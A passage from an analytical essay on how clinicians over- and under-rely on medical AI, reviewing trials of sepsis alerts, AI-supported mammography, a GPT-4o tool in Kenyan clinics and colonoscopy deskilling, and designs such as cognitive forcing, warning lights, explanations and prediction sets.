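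A clinician would have to keep count of patients who never triggered an alert to notice the missed cases. Among 100 patients, about seven would have sepsis, and the model would flag two of them. A much better model that caught 60% of cases would still flag two or fewer of the seven about one time in ten, so the clinician couldn't reliably distinguish the two models from experience. The 38,455 hospital stays include roughly 2,500 cases of sepsis, which is enough to tell them apart.

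The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient a few weeks earlier, and the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But even accurate alerts can be too many for a short-staffed ward, so the complaints didn't show how many cases the model was missing.

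#### What replaced the model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

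They suggest that one weakness of the original was its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so if her order sets off an alert, she may count the same evidence twice.

The researchers tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the second version would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

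| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the original everywhere. At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the patients the original flagged developed sepsis. But thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one copying its neighbour's could get a very different alert.

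The last row covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score for them. Michigan's 60% sensitivity applies only to the other 70% of septic patients, so the score identified about 42% of all septic patients there. Some of the rest may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert.

The model also looks worse when researchers count alerts instead of patients. It produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the alert threshold many times. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. About 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts were correct, or roughly 24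 false alerts for each true one. A manager who sees the per-patient figures and a nurse who responds to each alert could reasonably disagree about whether the model is good.

#### How reliance can flatter a model

Wong and colleagues tested a live system, so its alerts could affect which patients they counted as septic. They counted a patient with failing organs as septic if a doctor had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A false alert might lead a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason. The patient would then meet the definition, and the alert would count as correct. Over-reliance could therefore make a model look more accurate than it is.

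The researchers acknowledge this risk and found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived. That is only partly reassuring, because all four systems had already been using the original's alerts, which could have inflated the earlier rates too. Their definition of sepsis also leaves out septic patients who never got antibiotics, whom a missing alert could harm most.

### Breast screening in Sweden

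The evidence from breast screening is much stronger. The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women in Sweden to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists as they read.

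Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final analysis. It added interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds in women whom the screening had cleared. Sánchez sets out the results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
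| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. If every reading counts the same, this implies that only about 12% of women in the AI group had two readers.

The interval-cancer rate, a measure of safety, was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse, but it can't establish that it was better. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer at stage T2 or higher (38, compared with 48).

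Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that were found at screening. For the AI group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The AI group had about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group about 6.8, although randomisation should have given them similar numbers of cancers. The difference probably consists mostly of cancers in the standard group that nobody had found yet. Finding such a cancer raises sensitivity both when early detection could save the woman's life and when the cancer would never have harmed her (overdiagnosis).

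*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, is hopeful because most of the extra cancers found in the trial were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so it remains uncertain whether this hope is justified.

#### How benefit and over-reliance can coexist

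The NHS readers in the eye-tracking experiment missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. The MASAI trial doesn't contradict that result, because it compared the overall results of two ways of organising screening, which combine all the gains and losses.

Norwegian data can help estimate how large a hidden loss could be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined the version of Transpara that MASAI used. That version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. If the same 87% applied in Sweden, standard reading of 100,000 mammograms would find about 435 cancers with the top score and 65 with lower scores.

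Suppose low scores reassured radiologists so much that they missed half of those 65 cancers, or about 32. MASAI's figures imply 140 more cancers found per 100,000 women with AI. The trial's main results would be the same whether radiologists found 172 extra cancers elsewhere and missed 32 through over-reliance, or found 140 extra and missed none for that reason.

In the AI group, a woman with a low score also had only one reader, so there was no second reader to catch a missed cancer. Many missed cancers would later appear as interval cancers, and the interval cancer rate did not rise, so the extra cancers missed can't have greatly outnumbered the extra cancers found. But the AI group may still have missed some cancers that standard screening would have found. Researchers could look for these by running the software on the standard group's mammograms afterwards and comparing how many low-scoring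 cancers the radiologists in each group had found.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent third reader, and the radiologists did not see its results during their own readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. Over-reliance could not have affected the radiologists' own readings, but it could have influenced the meeting where the final decision was made.

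### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult, a language model tool, with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma, provide the care there and often can't consult a senior colleague. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

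The tool used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. It read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns. It also gave advice, which officers could accept, change or ignore. The tool ran automatically, whereas an earlier version worked only when officers pressed a button.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and suffering harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

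After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw result pointed in the opposite direction, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. Because the estimate changes direction with the adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one, since the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate.

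#### Did diagnosis improve?

Family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. This is good evidence of better records, and probably of somewhat better decisions. But clinicians using the tool could copy parts of its advice into their notes, so their records could improve more than their own thinking did.

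The specific decisions the researchers checked changed less. They found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or identified malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

The effect on prescribing was much larger in a Tanzanian trial. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* reported that health workers prescribed antibiotics to 37% of sick young children in clinics with a digital decision tool and to 76% in other clinics. The clinics with the tool also got extra diagnostic tests, training and mentoring, so the software may account for only part of the difference.

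#### What officers did with red alerts

The Kenyan trial also measured reliance more directly than MASAI did. The physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts, and judged both the advice and the officer's response:

| Quality of the advice | Outputs | | Officer's response | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate, or mostly so | 918 | | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | | Followed it partly | 573 |
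| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 | | Did not follow it | 232 |

The reviewers considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified. The officer fully followed the advice in at most 195 of these unjustified decisions, and the advice was unsafe in at most 42. In the rest, at least 479, the officer departed from advice that was neutral or better. Under-reliance was therefore the more common error in these clinics, at least when the alert was red.

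Some departures from the advice may have been more sensible than they appeared. An officer might have known that a patient couldn't afford a test but not recorded it. Officers who followed only part of the advice could also have followed the important part. Still, the departures may help explain why a tool that gave mostly good advice did not clearly reduce treatment failure.

### Colonoscopy and unaided skill

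Colonoscopy trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which detection software raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second. In the first trial, the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than one centimetre.

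Studies of AI-assisted colonoscopy have found improvements in different groups of doctors. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, the adenoma detection rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it. The improvement was statistically significant only among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. A Norwegian study found an improvement only among less experienced doctors.

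Detecting more polyps doesn't always help patients. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may cause anxiety and lead to extra procedures without preventing cancer. Long-term studies of cancer deaths are still lacking.

#### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how well doctors find adenomas without AI after getting used to it. Deskilling means losing skill through relying on automation.

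Four Polish centres introduced AI detection software for colonoscopy in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

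Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But every centre introduced AI at about the same time, so the study had no group of doctors who carried on without it, and other changes that winter could have contributed to the drop.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and, based on the study's counts, at most about 60 colonoscopies each with AI at these centres. If AI caused the drop, they had probably become less watchful on days without it rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They might regain their watchfulness much faster than they could relearn how to recognise adenomas.

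The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so most of the missed growths may have been less dangerous. But advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate fall.

#### The Norwegian study

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

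| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When researchers measured unaided detection | While doctors were using AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| After AI was introduced (Poland) or removed (Norway) | 22.4% | 30.0% |
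| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The second row may explain much of the disagreement. If AI makes doctors less watchful only while they use it regularly, Budzyń and colleagues would detect the effect and Pedersen and colleagues might not. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. When a hospital's AI software fails, its doctors are in the same situation as those in the Polish study, because they were using AI the day before.

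The difference in the third row could matter as much. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would leave out many of the losses. The two results are also closer than they look, because for experienced doctors the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of detection, and the Polish interval includes falls as small as 11%.

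The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed little sign of learning as a group. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it, but only two of the seven improved. Those two had fairly high detection rates from the start and did more than half of the group's examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. After allowing for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, or almost no change.

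These doctors also gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group that gained the same practice without AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection.

The Polish result is a reasonable warning, but it is too uncertain to show that AI makes doctors worse. A better test would randomise when each centre gets the software and measure unaided detection repeatedly, both during use and afterwards.

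### What override logs can tell a hospital

Few hospitals can run a trial of every tool they buy, but the software usually keeps a log, which may record when each alert appeared, who responded, what they chose and how long they took. The log is an inexpensive source of information about reliance, but a hospital needs other data to interpret it.

A log on its own shows whether the number of alerts is manageable and whether staff are starting to ignore them. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an early alert process produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The hospital set the threshold for its next model to avoid this, accepting a sensitivity of 76% instead of its target of 80%. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence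 greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

Like any agreement rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss does not show whether the dismissed alerts were wrong. Suppose 120 of a hospital's 1,000 alerts are correct, and nurses dismiss 880. They might be acting on all 120 correct alerts, or dismissing alerts at random and acting on only about 14 of the correct ones. To tell these apart, the hospital has to match each response to the patient's outcome.

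Clicking a response to an alert doesn't prove that anyone acted on the alert. A nurse may choose "Will Notify MD Immediately" because it is the quickest way to close the window. The hospital can check whether a doctor's order followed, and whether most responses came too fast for anyone to have read the alert.

#### Reviewing a sample

A hospital could go further by using the Kenyan trial's method, in which experts read a sample of alerts, judge whether the advice was right, and then judge the response. A few hundred cases are enough to reveal widespread under-reliance if most of the advice is good.

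Over-reliance takes much more work to measure, because it can only occur when the advice is wrong. More accurate systems make fewer errors, so experts must review more outputs to find enough of them. The Kenyan reviewers read 1,000 outputs and found 42 that were unsafe or inappropriate. If staff followed half of those 42, the estimated rate of over-reliance would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. For a margin of five points, a hospital would need nearly 400 wrong outputs, and at the Kenyan rate its experts would have to review more than 9,000 outputs to find them.

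#### Patients without an alert

Omission errors leave no response in the log, but a hospital can still look for them among patients who turned out to have sepsis and never triggered an alert. If these patients wait longer for antibiotics than similar patients did before the hospital adopted the system, staff may be taking the absence of an alert as reassurance. Staff may also be busy with alerts for other patients, so the hospital would need to check how the workload had changed.

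This comparison requires scores from before staff could see any alerts. The easiest way to get them is to run the model silently for a few months first. Similarly, the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues kept Epic's original model calculating scores in the background after the new version took over the alerts. A silent period also lets the hospital test the model on its own patients before alerts can affect anyone's decisions.

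#### Reasons for an override

Some hospitals ask staff to log why they dismissed an alert. A reason such as "already on antibiotics" is useful because it shows that the alert came too late. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator, and cites the ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that clinicians should record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one. The reasons for accepting may be the more valuable of the two. If a hospital asks for reasons only when staff disagree, agreeing becomes the easier choice, and the hospital has no record of why staff followed an alert that was wrong.

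## Changing what the professional sees and when

A hospital that finds its staff following wrong outputs can change what appears on the screen without changing the model. It can hide the output until the doctor has given an opinion, put a warning on doubtful outputs, add an explanation, or show several possible diagnoses instead of one. Each change may affect how doctors respond to right outputs as well as wrong ones, so a test has to measure both responses.

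Suppose a change makes doctors more sceptical of the software in general. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let g be the number of percentage points the change adds to doctors' accuracy when the AI is wrong, and c the number it takes away when the AI is right. The overall effect on accuracy is:

(1 − a) × g − a × c

If g is 20 and c is 5, the change adds 5 points with an AI that is right 60% of the time and subtracts 2.5 points with one that is right 90% of the time. General scepticism therefore helps less as AI improves. A change that helped doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones would be useful with any AI that sometimes makes mistakes, but it is much harder to design.

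### Asking for an opinion first

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that users have to think before accepting an output. The software can make them wait, show the output only when they ask for it, or require their own answer first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested these designs with lay people who were trying to cut carbohydrates from meals. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an AI's suggestion and explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

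Requiring a doctor to record an answer before seeing the AI's should protect her from anchoring on it, but could also make her cling to her own. In a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, and randomised whether they saw the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own opinion. Among both lay people and physicians, those who saw the suggestion first did worse when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's own account of the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when the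 early suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model.

#### The trial by Everett and colleagues

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a diagnostic partner. After the physician and the AI had each assessed a case, it could set out where they agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues used in their 2024 trial.

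| | Physicians | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer first | 27 | 85% |
| Answered first, then saw the AI's answer | 43 | 82% |
| Usual resources only | The same 43, before they saw the AI's answer | 75% |
| AI alone | None | 87% |

The 75% comes from the physician-first group's own initial answers, so some of that group's improvement could have come from looking at the case a second time.

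Scores were 3 points higher when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The trial therefore does not support the idea that the physician should always go first.

The trial by Everett and colleagues doesn't show that the AI should always go first, because its AI did very well on the cases and the researchers planted no errors. With an AI that accurate, almost anything that led physicians to follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Xu and colleagues found the advantage of answering first in the cases their AI got wrong, and the Everett trial had too few such cases to test for that advantage.

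The physician-first group also didn't get an independent second opinion. Physicians pasted their own answers into the chat with the case. The instructions told the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it often seems not to have done so. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 consultations. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had been given them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A physician who reads her own ideas in the AI's answer may take them as confirmation and count the same evidence twice.

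Programmers could fix this by giving the model only the case and withholding its answer until the physician has given hers. The physician-first group might have done better with that fix, because the AI would have offered more diagnoses that the physicians had missed.

The physician-first design has a clear advantage for researchers because it records how each physician's answers changed. After physicians saw the AI's answer, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital should look for over-reliance in those 12 cases. In the AI-first group, researchers cannot tell which mistakes the physicians would have made without the AI.

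#### What a first opinion costs

Physicians who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, the gap grew to about 90 seconds.

Radiologists can likewise read a scan with the AI's marks already on it, or read it without them first and then switch them on. A 2023 review of lung CT, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, found that sensitivity was about 2 points higher with the second method, based on two studies. But that method increased reading time, while showing the marks from the start reduced it. The review describes the faster method as much more feasible for radiologists with full schedules.

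With some tools, professionals cannot record their own judgment each time before seeing the output. The Epic sepsis model, for example, rescores patients too often for nurses to do this. Cognitive forcing suits decisions that professionals already make one at a time, such as reading a scan or setting bail.

#### How jurors see it

A radiologist may have a legal reason to read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In March 2026, Michael Bernstein, Michael Bruno and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Health* in which 282 mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice case. The radiologist had failed to report an abnormality that the AI flagged. About 75% of jurors faulted the radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability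 perception* presents the study as evidence that how a clinician works with AI affects whom people blame for harm.

If the two groups of jurors were about the same size, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so it is probably real. But both radiologists made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm, and the one who read the scan twice had more chances to find the abnormality. The jurors seem to have given credit for a careful process, or perhaps they saw the single reading as a sign that the radiologist hadn't taken the case seriously.

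The mistake in this case was under-reliance, since the AI was right. The trade journal AJMC (2026) notes that the study leaves open whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. She might look worse, because she had read the scan without AI and still found nothing. The experiment also measured blame rather than accuracy. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers have only theoretical grounds for expecting double reading to reduce anchoring and automation bias. A hospital could adopt it for legal protection and find that radiologists glance at the scan, click "no finding" and wait for the AI.

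### Warning lights

A warning shown only on doubtful outputs adds no work for the doctor when the AI is likely to be right. Qazi and colleagues tested one in their 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

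The design combined two cues. The general cue showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The second cue was a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

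This result is encouraging because the AI training in the earlier Qazi trial had not been enough to stop planted errors from misleading physicians. But everyone in the treatment group got both cues, so it is unclear which one worked. The light seems more likely, because a benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't help a physician decide which recommendations to doubt.

The benefit would also be smaller where errors are rarer. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. If one case in ten had an error, instead of one in two, the same effect would add only about 1.5 points overall.

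#### When the light is wrong

A traffic-light rating is itself a decision-support category with its own thresholds, and it can be wrong. A red light on a correct recommendation may lead a doctor to reject it, and a green light on a wrong one may stop her from checking it.

Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and the light can be only red or green. It wrongly turns red for 90 of the 900 correct recommendations. The doctor notices half of the errors without the light. With it, she notices 90% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green, because green reassures her.

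| | No light | Light turns red for 80 of the 100 errors | Light turns red for 30 of the 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of red recommendations that are wrong | n/a | 47% | 25% |
| Share of green recommendations that are wrong | n/a | 2.4% | 8% |
| Errors the doctor follows | 50 | 26 | 66 |

The better light halves the number of errors she follows. With the worse light, she follows more errors than she would with no light, even though a green recommendation is slightly safer than average. She mistakenly treats an 8% chance of error as close to zero.

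How well a light works probably depends on where the errors come from. Qazi and colleagues deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations, so a different model that solved the case correctly could easily have detected the conflict. ChatGPT's natural errors may be harder to catch, because three other models trained on much of the same text could well make the same errors, and their agreement would then add little information. A trial using recommendations that ChatGPT actually got wrong would be a much better guide to how the light would perform in a hospital.

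A stronger test would also randomise the colour of the light. If physicians accepted the same wrong recommendation more often under a green light than with no light, the difference would measure the harm done by a misleading green light.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations, hoping doctors will spot bad reasoning in the AI's output. The heatmaps in the trial of the biased X-ray model made little difference. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied written explanations with 257 Chinese medical students in their clinical years.

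Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. They divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be correct, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73% of the time. About half of the students also got a paragraph of medical reasoning with it. The table gives the average share of points that students put on the correct drug after seeing the advice:

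| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With an explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. At this AI's accuracy, the net gain was 3.3 points. If these two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time.

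That average combines a harm and a benefit of similar size. Among students whose first choice was correct and who then got wrong advice, those given an explanation ended with 21.3% of their points on the correct drug, compared with 35.7% for those without one. Among students who started out wrong and got right advice, the figures were 88.4% with an explanation and 74.6% without. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

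Khanna and colleagues account for this with a model in which the AI writes equally convincing explanations for right and wrong advice. If that is true, how convincing an explanation sounds has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't affect a student's estimate. A student can still learn from the content, for instance if it mentions a blood result she had overlooked. But she has to check the content against what she knows, and the students in this experiment apparently checked too little.

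Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations selectively. For capable students who were appropriately unsure of themselves, explanations added 3.6 points when the AI was right and subtracted 12.4 when it was wrong, a small net loss if the AI is right 73% of the time. They calculate that it would be better to explain only the advice the AI is most confident about, or to give explanations mainly to less competent users. They did not test either policy. A hospital that adopted the second would have to decide which of its doctors were less competent, and tell the others why they were getting fewer explanations.

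#### Physicians and lay people

The lay people in the study by Xu and colleagues had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The AI was right for 10 of the 12 images each person saw. The researchers randomised which kind of explanation participants got, and measured how much the AI changed their accuracy in percentage points:

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
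|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every step that made the AI more helpful when it was right also made it more harmful when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, without helping them judge when to follow it.

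Physicians did not show this pattern, and Xu and colleagues describe experienced primary care physicians as resilient to the AI's errors, but the two groups did different tasks. Physicians named the disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses, and without AI their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy that starts at 11.5% cannot fall by 21 points, so the physicians' steady accuracy is partly due to the task's difficulty. The AI's suggestions still raised their first-guess accuracy by about 21 points overall, and physicians gained most from the version without an explanation.

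A fairer comparison is between the physicians and the 320 medical students who did the same task. According to Columbia DBMI, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more. That fits the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, whose participants were also students. Xuhai Xu, who led the dermatology study, thinks experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence. If so, explanations are riskiest for junior staff, who may also want them most.

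#### Explanations a specialist can check

Other dermatology research is more favourable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) tested the same 76 participants with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. They were significantly more accurate with the explanations, and the size of the gain was not related to dermatologists' experience.

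The kind of explanation may be one reason. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), describes a system built to give explanations that point to precise locations and use dermatologists' own terms. If the software points to an irregular border, a dermatologist can look at the border and disagree, whereas a paragraph of general medical reasoning gives her less to check.

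In the 2023 study, however, the explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Even when accuracy rises on average, as it did in 2024, it may still fall on the images the AI got wrong, as happened among the Chinese students.

### Showing several candidates

A single diagnosis doesn't show how close the alternatives were. Software can instead show a prediction set, a list long enough to include the right answer a stated share of the time (the coverage rate). A statistical method called conformal prediction can produce such sets with almost any model.

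Suppose a model gives breathless patients a probability for each of four diagnoses, and a hospital wants 90% coverage. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows, and who were not part of the model's training data, and notes the probability that the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. It then finds the cut-off that 90 of those 99 probabilities reach, say 15%. For each new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%:

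| | Pneumonia | Blood clot | Heart failure | Asthma | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% | Pneumonia |
| Patient B | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | Pneumonia or blood clot |
| Patient C | 30% | 28% | 22% | 20% | All four |

As long as new patients resemble the past ones, these lists will include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average. The model's own probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because the hospital sets the cut-off from real outcomes. With a single label, the doctor would have seen "pneumonia" for both patients A and B, but patient B's longer list gives her a reason to consider a clot too.

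The 90% is an average over all patients, and it can hide very poor coverage for some of them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and 100 have a rare one. If the lists include the true diagnosis for 882 of the 900 but only 18 of the 100, total coverage is still 90%. A doctor who sees "90% coverage" on the screen would not know that it was 18% for patients with the rare disease. Coverage can also fall without warning when the mix of patients changes, as happened to many hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

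Higher coverage requires longer lists. At 99% coverage, many patients might get a list of all four diagnoses, which gives the doctor no information. Long lists also did little to help the British family physicians whom Kourtidis and colleagues studied.

#### Tests with people

In 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets online with non-specialists. People who saw the sets were more accurate than people who saw fixed-length lists with the same coverage, which suggests that the sets' varying length helped. Fewer tests have involved practising professionals.

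Khanna and colleagues came close to one with their medical students. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. These are the average shares of points that students put on the correct drug:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug, no explanation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Two drugs, no explanation | 85.7% | 18.2% |
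| One drug, with an explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs, with an explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Without explanations, a second candidate added about 8 points when the AI was wrong and subtracted about 3 when it was right. These effects cancel out when the AI's accuracy is about 70%, by the formula at the start of this section. GPT-4o's accuracy was just above that, and the two formats did almost equally well overall.

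Khanna and colleagues instead emphasise that, when the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw two drugs and 3.1 points for those who saw one. They conclude that showing probabilities amplifies the harm of explanations. That is correct but incomplete, because students who saw two drugs were more accurate on the AI's errors without an explanation. Even with an explanation, they did better on those errors than students who saw one drug.

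The improvement may have come simply from the second drug sometimes being the right one. This was also not a test of prediction sets, because every student in this group got exactly two candidates, however doubtful the case, and nobody told them how often the correct drug would be one of the two. In the researchers' example, the two probabilities add up to 100%, which wrongly implies that none of the other three drugs could be correct.

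### Handing the case back

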